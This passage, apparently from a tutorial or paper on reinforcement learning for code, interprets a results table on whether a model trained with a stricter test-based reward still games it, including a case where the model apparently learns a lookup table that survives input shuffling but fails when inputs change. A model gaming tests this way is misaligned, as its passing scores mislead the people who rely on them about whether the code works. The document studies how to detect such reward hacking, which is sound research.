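| Shortcut moved | 84 | 82 | 57 | 56 | 1 |
| Check too strict | 58 | 45 | 45 | 57 | 12 |
| Shortcut gone, no gain | 56 | 55 | 54 | 55 | 1 |

When the check works, both gaps are small and the model writes many more correct programs than the control. Its pass rate on the visible tests is lower than the control's, which is a good sign here because fewer incorrect programs pass.

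When the shortcut has moved, shuffling produces a gap of only 2 points, which still suggests success, but adding 10 produces a further gap of 25 points. The model sorts no better than the control and has probably learned a table that shuffling doesn't disrupt.

The overly strict check produces a 13-point gap under shuffling, and 12 of those points come from correct programs. The gap could be mistaken for reward hacking, but the check may, for example, be rejecting valid orderings of tied entries. The designer should correct the expected output and train again.

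In the last case, the shortcut is gone, but the model writes no more correct programs than the control. The reward now measures the model's ability more accurately, which is useful in itself and similar to what Zhang found with the stricter MBPP tests. If most groups contained no passing program, easier tasks or partial credit could help.

If the control had also reached 73% correct programs with small gaps, the extra versions of the tasks would explain the improvement, and the designer could keep those versions and drop the stricter reward.
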